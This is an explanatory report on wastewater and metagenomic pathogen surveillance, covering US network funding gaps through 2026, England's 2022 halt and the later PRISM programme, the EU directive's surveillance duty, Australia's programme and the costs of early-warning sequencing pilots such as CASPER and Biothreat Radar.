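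The weak point is the response to a warning, and RAND's result depends on how well public health measures work. In early 2020, most Western governments had weeks of warning from Wuhan and acted late. *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* estimates that early-detection systems would have found COVID-19 only about three days (0.4 weeks) sooner, and stresses that detection must lead to a coordinated response. Sewage also gives little indication of how severe a disease is, whereas hospitals can see that their patients are seriously ill. The Washington Examiner applied RAND's figure directly to the NWSS, but the network reaches less than half the population, and publication delays could use up much of a five-day lead.

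There is little other evidence, but it is consistent with RAND's. As of 2024, nobody had done a cost-benefit study of wastewater surveillance, according to CIDRAP's *National Academies*, a news report on a review of the network. A later study, *Economic evaluation of wastewater surveillance in Ontario, Canada*, calibrated a model with real data on infections, hospital admissions and deaths. It found testing cost-effective in various COVID-19 outbreaks, especially fast ones like the first Omicron wave. The Brown University Pandemic Center also considers the available evidence limited but favorable.

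### The 2026 act did not secure the program

Congress has never given the network a dedicated budget line. The CDC put more than $500 million of supplemental funding into it between 2021 and 2024, mostly through state health agencies. Amy Kirby, the network's director, said in 2023 that the CDC had planned for the initial money to last until 2025. After that, the government kept the program going with unspent COVID-era funds.

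The Trump administration's budget proposal for fiscal year 2026 would have cut spending on the network from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. Peggy Honein, who directs the responsible CDC division, told the Associated Press that the smaller budget would "sustain some of the most critical activities" but would probably force the agency to set priorities. Larsen said in the Maxwell School's *Larsen Speaks to Newsweek About Funding Cuts* (2026) that $25 million would pay for surveillance in only a few states. He said the country could still follow seasonal viruses such as influenza, but would lose sewage testing as a tool against outbreaks of measles, polio or Ebola.

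The budget documents do not support either of two differing accounts of the program's funding from Congress. Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) reported that the network seemed to have escaped the crisis when President Trump signed the year's appropriations act on February 3. *Take Action By Jan 30!*, from the advocacy newsletter peoplescdc, had described the program as receiving annual funding from Congress.

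The act's explanatory statement, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, has a table that divides the CDC's money among named activities. It lists items as small as $3.5 million for harmful algal blooms, but none for wastewater. In earlier years, the CDC was expected to follow such tables but not legally required to. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) explains that Section 236 of the 2026 act made them binding. The act also generally provided no new emergency money for health programs, according to a separate Congressional Research Service report (2026). The CDC's line-by-line budget table has no wastewater entry for 2025, for 2026 or in the request for 2027.

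The CDC could still have paid for sewage testing from a broader budget line. The most likely one was Emerging Infectious Diseases, which received $224 million, but the network's usual $125 million would have taken more than half of it. Two months after the signing, ASM and 18 other organizations told Congress that supplemental funds had been the network's only support, that the CDC had exhausted them, and that nothing would be left for the national program after September 30, 2026. ASM had asked for at least $120 million for 2026 and now asked for the same amount for 2027. Water Online was right that the network would survive the year, but only because earlier funding had not quite run out.

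### A gap at 200 sites

Verily's contract was due to end in August 2026. The CDC planned to extend it to September 14 to allow time for a new competition, but did not award the next contract, again to Verily, until September 28. By then the CDC's website was warning of a "brief gap" in data from about 200 sites, around 15% of the network, and sampling at those sites was still restarting on October 9. Ladyzhets pointed out that the interruption came as COVID-19 was rising in the Northeast. Other sites kept reporting, so the harm was probably small, but a gap of a few weeks would have been more harmful at the start of a measles outbreak.

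The new contract runs for several years, according to *Verily Health Awarded CDC Contract for National Wastewater Surveillance System* (Pennic, 2026). It covers routine tests, extra testing for threats such as bird flu, genetic sequencing and possibly metagenomic sequencing. The CDC awarded it two days before the fiscal year ended, when federal agencies often commit money that would otherwise expire, so the last of the older funds may be paying for it. Multi-year federal contracts usually let the government decide each year whether to continue, so this one gives the sites more time but doesn't guarantee the money.

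### The 2027 budget and two bills

CDC's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, has no line for wastewater. The request, *Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees*, refers only to "community-level surveillance tools" within Emerging Infectious Diseases. CDC did request another $45 million for Biothreat Radar, a newer program built around metagenomic sequencing. In a draft, a House subcommittee encouraged CDC to continue sewage testing but did not specify an amount. As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have given the wastewater network its own budget line.

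Two bills would give the network a firmer legal basis. One is the SEWER Act, which Representative Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, introduced in January 2025. It would provide $150 million a year from 2026 through 2030 and make clear that utilities need not take part, according to congress.wiki (2025). The House sent it to committee, where it appears to have stayed.

The PREDICT Act has broader support. Senators Tim Scott, a Republican, and Cory Booker, a Democrat, introduced it in March 2026, and two more Republicans, a Democrat and an independent have joined them. It would have the CDC award grants for sewage testing, write a national strategy and build a dashboard for sharing data. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised to help Scott advance it and called wastewater surveillance "very personally important to me". As of May, the bill had not moved beyond its introduction,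 according to congress.wiki (2026).

Even if either bill passed, the network's funding would still depend on annual appropriations. Congress normally authorizes a program in one law and funds it in another, but it can fund a program without specifically authorizing it. Many CDC programs have no specific authorization and rely on the health secretary's general powers, according to the Congressional Research Service. The appropriations committees could therefore have given the network a budget line at any time since 2021.

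### Why a cheap program had no budget line

Neither cost nor party politics explains the omission. The $120 million that ASM requested is about 1.3% of the CDC's $9.2 billion core budget, and the PREDICT Act's sponsors came from both parties.

The emergency money is probably a large part of the explanation. While it lasted, appropriators could support the network without paying for it, and it lasted longer than predicted. Axios warned of a crunch in 2024, Kirby's plan ran out in 2025, and the deadline in ASM's letter was September 30, 2026. The network survived each date, so a legislator with other urgent requests could reasonably conclude that the CDC would find the money again.

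By the time the emergency funds ran low, the regular budget had little room for the network. The CDC's core funding rose by 9% in 2022 and 11% in 2023, then stayed roughly flat. With a flat total, a new $120 million line has to take money from programs that already have lines and supporters. Congress names more than 160 CDC programs in its tables, and most received about the same in 2026 as in 2025. Appropriators could have paid for the network out of budget growth if they had added it in 2022 or 2023.

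The administration also gave Congress little reason to act. Kennedy praised sewage testing, but the 2027 request specifies no amount for it and would cut the CDC's funding by 18% on a comparable basis. Supporters in Congress could sponsor a bill or encourage the agency in a draft report without having to cut anything else.

Few members of the public would complain if the network shut down, because most residents of a covered town probably do not know that anyone tests their sewage. Some people with Long COVID check the data before scheduling medical appointments. Rachel Poretsky, a Chicago microbiologist involved in Illinois's sewage testing, asks people who use the data to tell the scientists who produce it that they do, because researchers can cite that use in grant applications.

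### How states softened the fall

Most states had prepared for the funding to end, although headlines in 2026 warned that wastewater maps would stop showing data. The Sick Times asked 14 state health departments about their wastewater budgets, and eight replied.

| State | Funding for sewage testing, as of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ohio | Through July 2029 |
| Colorado | In full through July 2027; in part through July 2029, for higher-priority targets |
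| Washington | In full through July 2027; possibly a reduced program afterwards |
| Massachusetts, Utah | Through July 2027 |
| North Carolina | Through 2027 |
| Minnesota | "For the next couple of years" |
| Pennsylvania | May use other sources in 2027 if CDC money ends |

Researchers in Illinois and Missouri also expected testing there to continue into 2027. The six departments that did not reply may be worse off, since agencies with secure budgets have more reason to answer.

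Most of this money was federal. Most of the states that replied said their funding came entirely from CDC grants, and Honein said the same of most state programs nationally. States had stretched old grants over more years, in some cases by planning to test less. New York, which has one of the strongest programs, may sample fewer sites or sample less often, partly to turn an emergency operation into a routine one. That may be sensible, because weekly samples from fewer plants can still track a seasonal virus across a state. But the network would miss a small measles outbreak in an area whose plant no longer takes part.

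The delay gives states time to find their own money, but few appear to have done so. Allison Wheeler, who manages Colorado's program, said her department was already talking to state leaders about what to do after 2029. She said other states needed federal money just to get through the next year.

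## Wastewater surveillance in Europe: England's halt and the EU's legal duty

American sewage testing has continued on leftover emergency money. England's program covered a much larger share of its population, but the government stopped it in March 2022, less than two years after it began. That October, the European Commission proposed making sewage surveillance a permanent legal duty, and that duty is now EU law. The English and EU programs used the same technology in response to the same pandemic, so comparing them helps show how much a program's legal basis matters.

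### England's program at its largest

England's Environmental Monitoring for Health Protection (EMHP) program produced data from July 2020. By May 2021 it was sampling at 500 locations and covered about two-thirds of the population, according to the Guernsey Press article *Sewage Covid-19 testing now covers two-thirds of England’s population* (2021). The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which led the program by the end, puts final coverage at 74%, or about 42 million people, in *EMHP wastewater monitoring of SARS-CoV-2 in England* (2022).

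The program sampled sewage from about 302 treatment works three times a week, and each sample typically represented a town or city. It also sampled about 197 manholes four times a week for readings of smaller areas, and moved these sites to wherever health officials needed more detail. Together they produced about 1,700 samples a week. The present US network covers more than three times as many people and collects between 1,300 and 2,600 samples a week, assuming each site samples once or twice.

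An official cost figure is hard to find. If each English sample had cost as much as an American one does now, the program would have cost roughly $80 million to $160 million a year, or $2 to $4 for each person covered. England sent its samples to a few central laboratories, which probably lowered the cost.

Officials acted on the results. The health department said in 2021 that the program had helped identify the need for "surge testing" in places such as Bristol and Luton, where officials offered tests widely to find cases of a new variant. Sampling continued afterwards to check that the variant had gone. The program also tracked Omicron, and by late March 2022 it was detecting the BA.2 form at 92% of treatment works and the earlier BA.1 form at 29%.

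UKHSA described the wastewater data as experimental because they came from unaccredited research laboratories. It was still validating sewage testing as a way to track variants when the program stopped. A detection showed that a variant was present in an area, but not how many people had it.

### Why the government stopped

Sampling ended on 30 March 2022. A minister later told Parliament that the government had stood the program down "in response to the Government policy change to Living with COVID-19", according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. Under that policy, the government had lifted nearly all remaining restrictions in February. Associated Press' *UK easing COVID-19 testing, monitoring despite case uptick* (2022) reported that it then began closing large testing and monitoring programs, which some scientists feared would make new variants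 harder to spot.

England had a reasonable case for stopping. Sewage readings had helped officials decide where to send testing teams, and the government had less use for the readings once it no longer planned to send any teams.

But the timing was poor. Free tests for everyone ended on 1 April, and the BMJ article *UK scales back routine covid-19 surveillance* warned that most infections in England would then go unreported. According to the article, England would depend more on surveys that tested a sample of the population, which the government also planned to cut back. Sewage testing does not rely on people taking tests, so it became more useful just as the government stopped it. The virus was also widespread. In the program's last month, concentrations in sewage showed signs of rising in every region and had only just started to fall at most treatment works.

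The decision also ended a plan to use the network for other diseases. In 2021, the health department hoped the network would track viruses such as influenza after the pandemic and help the National Health Service (NHS) predict which areas would be hit hardest. When UKHSA announced the "pause", it said this kind of testing would probably be important in the future, but it did not keep a smaller version running for influenza.

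No law appears to have required the testing, so ministers could easily end the program without repealing legislation. The government had justified its arrangements with nine water companies as part of the response to the national emergency, according to a contract notice on Find a Tender, its procurement site.

### Scotland and Wales carried on

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran their own programs, and the minister referred to all three as still existing. The minister also said that England had done no COVID-19 sewage testing in the previous 12 months, so the minister's answer must date from at least a year after the English halt.

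The Scottish program was not especially secure. In March 2021, Scotland's environment agency extended it for only one more year. The government's later strategic framework said that wastewater sampling "must continue", but this was a policy statement, not a law. The Scottish Government's *Covid Wastewater surveillance* shows that, after the year was up, a member of the public had to file an information request to find out whether the testing had been renewed.

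### A small return, paid for as security

England took more than three years to start rebuilding its wastewater surveillance. In August 2025, UKHSA announced a £1.3 million development program to assess how well newer technologies could detect a range of viruses in sewage. The money came from the UK Integrated Security Fund, which pays for national security work across government. By July 2026, UKHSA had a new sampling system at 31 sites with tests for 12 priority pathogens, according to the UK government's progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026).

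The program is now called PRISM (Pathogen Risk Intelligence through Surveillance and Modelling) and covers around 25 million people, more than 40% of England's population. UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026) says the program tests for pathogens including influenza, RSV, norovirus and COVID-19, and received another £3 million from the security fund in September, about 12 pence for each person covered. UKHSA plans to add measles, mpox, bird flu and several rarer threats in the coming year, and is also trying out untargeted sequencing.

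PRISM is less useful to a hospital manager than the old program was, because it currently reports only whether a pathogen is present. In January, nearly every large treatment works will contain influenza, so a positive result is little evidence that infections are rising. A positive result is much more useful for a virus that should be absent, such as measles in a town with no known cases.

UKHSA reached 25 million people quickly because it already had a sampling network for polio, which it has run for the past four years as part of the country's polio elimination program. England stopped testing sewage for COVID-19 but kept testing it for polio, which it has a long-term goal of eliminating. PRISM is not yet permanent. UKHSA describes permanence as a longer-term ambition, and the security fund's grants are for developing the system, not for running it indefinitely.

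### What the EU directive requires

European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/3019* (2024) replaces a 1991 law on urban sewage treatment. A directive sets requirements that each member state must write into its own law. Article 17 tells every member state to set up a national system in which its health authorities and its wastewater authorities work together. Between them, they have to decide:

- which pathogens and other health indicators to monitor
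- where and how often to take samples
- who does the work and who pays for it
- how results reach health officials promptly.

The article lists the COVID-19 virus, poliovirus, influenza virus and "emerging pathogens" only as examples. Countries must consider recommendations from bodies such as the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and the World Health Organization when they choose what to monitor. The article sets no minimum number of sites or samples for any of these pathogens.

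The requirements become stricter once a country's health authority declares a public health emergency. The country must then test sewage from a representative spread of its population for the relevant pathogen, if the pathogen shows up in sewage. Testing must continue until the authority declares the emergency over. Only then could a government bound by this rule stop testing, as England did in 2022.

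Article 17 is most specific about antimicrobial resistance (AMR), which makes microbes hard to treat with drugs. Countries must monitor it in every urban area with a sewage load of at least 100,000 "population equivalents", a unit based on the load that one person produces. The Commission has to set a common method and a minimum sampling frequency. *Integrating AMR surveillance into wastewater monitoring systems in 2025* (Hock, Luiken and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from public institutes in several countries, already sets out a position on how to do this monitoring. The firmest duty therefore concerns a problem that develops over years rather than early warning of an outbreak.

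| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Write the directive into national law | 31 July 2027 |
| Adopt a national program for carrying out the whole directive | 1 January 2028 |
| Monitor antimicrobial resistance in large urban areas | About two years after the Commission adopts a common method, which was due by 2 July 2026 |
| Set up a data set of surveillance results, then update it every year | 31 December 2030 |

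The transposition deadline comes from EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3019* (2024), and the others come from the directive itself. If a country misses a deadline, the Commission can take that country to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines, whereas nobody had that power over the English program.

### Health surveillance inside a water law

Sewage surveillance was a small addition to a law that the EU was already revising. The Commission had evaluated the 1991 directive in 2019 and found gaps, such as pollution from storm overflows and small towns. According to the new directive's preamble, the evaluation also highlighted a need to harmonize health surveillance of sewage, with "the COVID-19 virus" as an example. That virus was almost unknown in 2019, so the drafters must have added at least the example later.

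The original proposal for the directive included surveillance, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)541* (2022). The European Parliament's *Urban wastewater treatment* (2024), a summary of the final act, lists surveillance last among the directive's purposes, after environmental protection, climate neutrality and access to sanitation. The directive came into force on 1 January 2025, as Agence Europe's *Revision of Urban Wastewater Directive came into force on 1 January* (2025) reported.

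Putting the duty in a water law had practical advantages. Treatment plants already take samples to show that they comply with pollution limits, so the directive could build on existing staff and routines. The directive also rests on the EU's powers over the environment, which are broader than its powers over national health policy. Legislators who wanted cleaner rivers could vote for it whatever they thought of pandemic preparedness. The US network has not been part of a broader law of this kind, and its supporters have had to ask for money for sewage testing alone.

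### Who pays, and the fight over a different bill

The directive leaves each country to divide the cost of surveillance between plant operators and public authorities. Article 17 provides no EU money for this, so a health ministry could still end up arguing with water utilities over who pays the laboratories.

The public dispute over costs is about another part of the directive. Large treatment plants must add a fourth cleaning stage to remove traces of drugs and other substances, and drug and cosmetics makers must pay at least 80% of its cost. El Español's *Bruselas quiere obligar a la industria farmacéutica y cosmética a pagar 4.000M* (2026) puts the bill for the two industries at €4 billion and the cost in Spain at €252 million.

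In June 2026, the European Parliament called for a pause in this rule. *EU lawmakers back wastewater cleanup rules suspension in right-wing alliance* (Weizman and Chiappa, 2026) describes the vote as symbolic and reports that supporters of the pause argued the charge could cause drug shortages. Parliament also asked for a new study of which industries should pay, according to *EU-Abwasserrichtlinie* (APA-OTS, 2026), a press release from the Austrian drug industry.

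The industries then won a more important victory on 3 September, when an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended annulling the rule, according to *Abwasserreinigung* (2026) from PHARMIG, the same Austrian industry group. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, writes that the EU had never shown how it arrived at charging two industries 80% of the bill, but is also skeptical of the industry's warning that the directive would drive manufacturing abroad. The Commission still calls its cost assessment "robust", and the court should rule in 2027, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa activa salvaguardas a medicamentos ante la Directiva de Aguas* (2026).

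Surveillance does not depend on the industries' money, so Article 17 could remain in force if the court struck down only the payment rule. The indirect risk is greater. Without the industries' contribution, utilities and taxpayers would have to pay for the fourth stage, and sewage testing would compete with it for the same budgets. Redacción Médica's *La pharma carga contra la Directiva de Aguas tras el revés judicial* (2026) reports that the drug industry's European associations are also demanding a revision of the directive. That could reopen the rest of the text.

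### Little sign of national laws yet

Member states still have until July 2027 to write the directive into national law, and few appear to have got far. Spain is creating a scheme called Hebar for epidemiological surveillance, according to Redacción Médica. It is hard to say how many of the 27 countries now test sewage regularly, or what they test for. The data sets required by the directive should eventually show this, but the first are not due until the end of 2030.

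### Australia's three-year program

Australia's new public health agency, the Australian Centre for Disease Control, runs a national sewage testing program. An official inquiry into the COVID-19 response recommended the agency for immediate action, and the government introduced legislation to establish it in 2025, according to the agency's *Our achievements* (2025). The program tests for COVID-19, influenza, RSV and polio at 48 sites, which the agency chose with the states for their population or their chance of catching an imported disease early, such as near airports. A contractor collects and analyzes the samples. The program will run for three years at first, with regular evaluations to help decide whether it should continue, according to the agency's *National Wastewater Surveillance Program* (2026). Its public dashboard was not yet live in October 2026. The program follows state efforts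 such as Queensland's, which monitored COVID-19 variants in five areas until December 2025, according to the Queensland Government's *Wastewater surveillance*.

### How much the legal basis explains

England's program depended on the pandemic response and ended when the government changed its pandemic policy, although the technology had not failed and the network had 500 working sites. The EU duty is much harder to cancel, because ending it would take either a court ruling or a new law proposed by the Commission and approved by both the Parliament and the member states' governments. The same procedure also makes the duty slow to start, with the first data sets due eight years after the Commission's proposal.

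Scotland and Wales complicate this explanation. They faced the same pandemic as England, and their governments kept testing for at least another year without any EU duty to do so. A program can therefore outlast an emergency without a legal duty, at least for a while, if ministers want the data and keep funding it. A legal duty is useful because it still applies when ministers lose interest.

How well Article 17 would do that is unknown, because no government has yet had to obey it during a budget squeeze. A finance ministry looking for savings could comply on paper with a short list of pathogens and monthly samples from a few plants. Belgium weakened its indoor air law without repealing it, by postponing the law's duties for years. An EU member state cannot postpone the directive's deadlines by itself, but it has wide discretion over how much testing to do.

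Too little testing in normal years would also weaken the emergency rule, because a plant's readings are hard to interpret without a record of its usual levels. A country that expanded from five plants to 100 after declaring an emergency would have no such record for the other 95. It would also need time to sign contracts, train staff and find laboratories, during the weeks when early warning is most useful.

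## Metagenomic surveillance: public pilots and private money

The EU's sewage law mentions "emerging pathogens". Metagenomic sequencing might find one that nobody has listed, which PCR cannot do. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) was an early blueprint for continuous metagenomic sequencing at sites around the world. The Nucleic Acid Observatory project began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is now part of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

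Private donors have paid for most of the American sewage network that SecureBio helps run. The US government has asked Congress two years in a row to fund a public system called Biothreat Radar, and in the first year Congress provided little of the extra money requested.

### From a sample to an alarm

Programs differ in their details, but most follow the same steps:

1. Staff collect sewage, waste from airplane toilets or nasal swabs. They usually pool swabs from many people to save on sequencing.
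2. A laboratory extracts the genetic material and breaks it into short fragments. Some methods favor viruses over bacteria without selecting particular viruses.
3. A machine reads both ends of each fragment, which produces a "read pair".
4. Software compares the reads with databases of known genomes and raises an alert if any match a dangerous pathogen.
5. Other software searches for signs of a pathogen that is not in the databases.
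6. Scientists examine the flagged reads and look for others that overlap with them, so that they can reconstruct more of the genome.

The fifth step relies on several kinds of clue. An unfamiliar sequence may partly resemble a known pathogen. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* gives the hypothetical example of a sequence that matches no known virus but encodes a protein much like the one influenza uses to enter cells. A sequence may also show signs of genetic engineering. SecureBio's software once flagged a modified cytomegalovirus, a common herpesvirus, which turned out to come from harmless vaccine research at one of the sampling sites. A sequence that keeps doubling at several sites also deserves attention, even if nobody recognizes it. Detecting growth requires months of earlier samples for comparison, so a laboratory has to start sampling before an outbreak.

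If the finding holds up, laboratories can design a PCR test for the new sequence and run it cheaply at hundreds of sites. The role of metagenomic sequencing is to identify what this larger network should look for. Both methods require enough of the pathogen's genetic material to reach the sample.

### What it costs to find a known virus

A virus's share of the material in sewage depends on how many residents are infected, how much virus they shed and how the laboratory prepares the sample. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Microbe*, SecureBio researchers and colleagues studied the sensitivity of sewage sequencing by comparing sequencing data with estimates of how many people were infected at the time.

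Suppose that one fragment in 10 million comes from a particular virus in a week when 1% of residents catch it. This is a round assumption of about the right size for the COVID-19 virus, and the true share could easily be ten times higher or lower for another virus or laboratory. The share should fall in proportion to the number of infections, so at 0.1% it would be one in 100 million. A single matching fragment might be contamination, so suppose also that the laboratory wants enough sequencing to expect ten. Then

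read pairs needed = 10 ÷ (1 ÷ 100,000,000) = 1 billion.

CASPER, the network SecureBio helps to run, sequences about a billion read pairs from each sample. A read pair is typically 300 DNA letters long. Illumina, which makes the sequencing machines, has advertised a price of about $2 per billion letters, so a billion read pairs cost about $600 at that price.

| Residents infected that week | New infections in a city of 1 million | Read pairs needed | Sequencing cost per site per week |
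|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 million | $60 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 billion | $600 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 billion | $6,000 |

If infections double every five days, an outbreak takes about 17 days to grow from the level in the bottom row to the level in the middle row. Detecting it 17 days earlier would cost another $5,400 a week at each site. The table excludes the costs of staff, shipping and laboratory preparation.

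A program in Houston tests sewage this way for as little as $500 a sample, according to *U.S. Genomic Surveillance*, a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security study by Adalja, Cicero and colleagues (2026). At that price, two samples a week would cost $52,000 a year per site, or $52 million for 1,000 sites. The CDC has been spending more, roughly $96,000 a year per site, on its existing sewage network, but that figure covers much more than laboratory work. Houston's ability to detect rare viruses depends on how many fragments it reads for $500.

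Some results are much better than the table implies. CASPER detected measles at a site serving more than a million people, and researchers in Cook County, Illinois, traced the signal to a single patient. That patient may have shed an unusual amount of virus, or the laboratory may have been lucky. SecureBio acknowledges that judging the network's sensitivity would require knowing how often it missed measles in places that had cases.

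### CASPER

CASPER, the Coalition for Agnostic Sequencing of Pathogens from Environmental Reservoirs, joins SecureBio with eight university groups and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes CASPER's public data from 1,206 samples taken at 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. That averages fewer than one sample every two weeks per site over the whole period. The sites include five in Chicago, several New York hospitals and the small town of Monett, Missouri.

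The network is still growing. Laboratories at the universities of Missouri and Wisconsin now sequence sewage weekly from 30 sites in 11 states and pass the results to health departments, according to Lungfish (2026), the collaboration they belong to. In 2024 their weekly tests in Columbia, Missouri, found influenza C, bird flu and hepatitis A as well as the expected viruses. The CDC's sewage network has more than 40 times as many sites, though.

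By March 2026 CASPER had detected measles 21 times. It had also detected mumps in sewage downstream of an international airport. The sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so the likely source was a recently vaccinated traveler, not an outbreak. A standard PCR test might not have distinguished the vaccine strain from a wild one.

Speed is the network's main weakness. Its fastest result took seven days. Marc Johnson's laboratory in Missouri found measles in a sample from March 9, 2026 and told a local health agency on March 16. SecureBio says results usually take 14 days from collection. A delay that long would more than use up the week of preparation that Colorado officials gained from their measles test.

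### Travelers, passengers and patients

Nasal swabs and airplane waste contain less irrelevant material than city sewage. SecureBio's Boston program, Zephyr, sends staff out on most days to collect swabs from volunteers in public places. By March 2026 it had collected more than 16,000 swabs and found four coronaviruses other than the one that causes COVID-19. Grimm, who worked on the MIT project's successor, says preparing and sequencing swabs takes under 24 hours, compared with 48 hours for sewage.

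In a pilot with the CDC and Ginkgo, a biotechnology company, human viruses made up a much larger share of the genetic material in airplane waste than in city sewage. By the formula above, a share ten times as large would cut the sequencing cost to a tenth. The result is preliminary, and airplane waste provides little information about infections among people who don't fly.

The CDC already has access to such samples through its Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance program, which asks arriving international passengers to volunteer a nasal swab and tests airplane wastewater. More than a million travelers had taken part by January 2026, according to the CDC. But Grimm wrote that CDC funding was restricted to tests for listed pathogens, which left metagenomic sequencing largely unfunded.

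The program's best-known recent success shows how hard it is to act on a detection. In June 2025 the program picked up the world's first known case of clade K, a new form of H3N2 influenza that the coming winter's vaccine matched poorly. The World Health Organization had chosen the strains for that vaccine in February. The CDC says its laboratories identified the new form in August, so the importance of the June sample probably became clear only later. Health officials could warn hospitals, but it was too late to change the vaccine.

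In Britain, UKHSA's mSCAPE program collects metagenomic data from hospital laboratories, so it can analyze infections serious enough to need treatment. In December 2024 the government announced plans to extend the underlying tests to as many as 30 National Health Service sites, after a London hospital's pilot identified pathogens in about six hours. UKHSA does not appear to have published a count of the sites now contributing. Hospital testing is fast and, unlike sewage testing, shows how ill people are, but it detects an outbreak only after someone has become sick enough to be admitted.

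### Donors pay for the sewage

Coefficient Giving, which has lost interest in far-UVC, is the main funder of SecureBio's part of CASPER. Through SecureBio, it also pays for sequencing at the University of Missouri. Inkfish, a private marine research organization, supports the Missouri and Wisconsin laboratories, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. Federal support has been smaller. The National Science Foundation supports one California laboratory, and SecureBio has tested sewage from military bases under contract (*Nucleic Acid Observatory Updates, April 2025* (2025)).

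In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, gave SecureBio $17.2 million as part of a wider program of grants. SecureBio has a year to cut the time from sample to result from 14 days to three. It also plans to start collecting swabs in three more cities and to sequence 80 billion read pairs a week. Its network was adding about 35 billion a week in May 2025, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Sharing Data*.

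If infections double every five days, an outbreak grows about 4.6-fold during the 11-day delay. A laboratory could make up for the delay by sequencing 4.6 times as much, which would detect the virus when it was that much rarer. Under the assumptions above, this would raise the weekly sequencing cost from $600 to about $2,800 a site, or an extra $3 million a year across 27 sites. Speeding up results is a better investment if the changes last, because every site added later also benefits. Most of the improvement should come from quicker shipping, automated laboratory work and faster data processing, not from new science.

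The other bottleneck is the cost of supplies, which SecureBio says has kept its laboratory running well below its capacity of more than 80 samples a week. At $600 per billion read pairs, the new weekly target would require about $2.5 million of sequencing supplies a year. Donors can afford that for a pilot, but they are less likely to pay for a national system, which SecureBio expects to cost much more. The grant is partly intended to show governments what such a system would cost.

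The grant also creates a conflict of interest, because SecureBio tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for their potential to help people make biological weapons. SecureBio responds that the money can fund only detection, that its AI team has separate leaders and budgets, and that the foundation placed no limits on what it can publish. These protections are sensible, but an organization might still hesitate to criticize a donor when much of its other work depends on that donor.

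### Biothreat Radar in the budget

Biothreat Radar first appeared in the Trump administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026. The plan was for the CDC and the Defense Department to build a system that could detect new pathogens within 24 hours, according to passages quoted in *CDC's Biothreat Radar*, an article in The New American, a magazine affiliated with the far-right John Birch Society. The program has no separate budget line. Most of the new money would go into two existing lines, one for public health genetic sequencing and one for the airport and port health stations that run the traveler program.

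| CDC budget item | Requested for 2026 | Enacted for 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Molecular Detection | $66.0 million | $43.0 million | $66.0 million |
| Travel and port health | $79.8 million | $57.8 million | $79.8 million |
| Immunization and respiratory diseases | $963.3 million | $913.3 million | $963.3 million |

The 2026 law gave the first two lines $45 million less than the administration had requested. ASM welcomed the Advanced Molecular Detection funding as the program's first increase since 2023, but the amount was still a third below the request. The administration then requested the same totals for 2027 as it had for 2026 and described the $45 million difference as the increase for Biothreat Radar.

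The third line is the most contentious. The request assigns its entire $50 million increase to Section 317, the program that supports vaccination in the states. But NACCHO, which represents local health departments, noted in June that the administration had indicated the increase would go to Biothreat Radar (NACCHO's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026)). If all of it did, Biothreat Radar's real increase would be $95 million, more than twice the advertised figure.

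The CDC's plans support NACCHO's reading. They keep immunization grants to 66 states, cities and territories at their 2026 level of $324 million, and describe the request for the program largely in terms of tracking respiratory pathogens. No existing vaccine grant would shrink to pay for the radar. But health departments could use more money. In fiscal year 2025, 18 jurisdictions asked for extra funds to buy vaccines during outbreaks. An early warning of measles is less useful to a county that can't afford to vaccinate people in response.

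In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill, *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), listed support for the president's request to "fully fund" Biothreat Radar. The bill's individual lines do not clearly add up to full funding. NACCHO's table shows $58 million for Advanced Molecular Detection, $8 million less than the request, and an increase of $15 million for Section 317 instead of $50 million. The bill may put the rest elsewhere, for example in Emerging Infectious Diseases, which would get another $44 million. The committee approved the bill along party lines, and the Senate had not yet released its version.

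Even full funding for the radar would not make up for cuts elsewhere. Adalja and colleagues estimate that the CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from 2020 to 2025, mostly on the sewage network and mostly from emergency funds. They put the total at $155 million for 2026 and $70 million in the 2027 request. The administration is proposing the radar to find unknown pathogens while cutting most of the money for finding known ones. The radar would also depend on the older network's sites, sample collectors and local health staff.

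Grimm's alternative would build mainly on existing CDC programs and cost up to $100 million a year. The plan allots $44 million to swabs at 20 airports, $10 million to airplane waste at six airports and $26 million to samples from patients who tested negative for known viruses. Grimm estimates from simulations that the airport swabs could detect a new respiratory pathogen before it had infected 0.015% of air travelers. Grimm's employer might benefit from such a program. But the parts are cheap enough that Congress could fund one and check whether it works as promised before paying for the others.

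### An alarm nobody knows how to answer

*Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that the greatest need is for people and procedures that can turn a signal into a decision. It describes a case from 2025, when a contractor sequencing American sewage told public health leaders just before a holiday weekend that it had found fragments of the COVID-19 virus's spike protein together with apparently synthetic material. The contractor could not rule out something malicious, and its warning contained unlabeled diagrams and technical jargon. Public health leaders needed several days and urgent help from experts to establish that the material was laboratory contamination.

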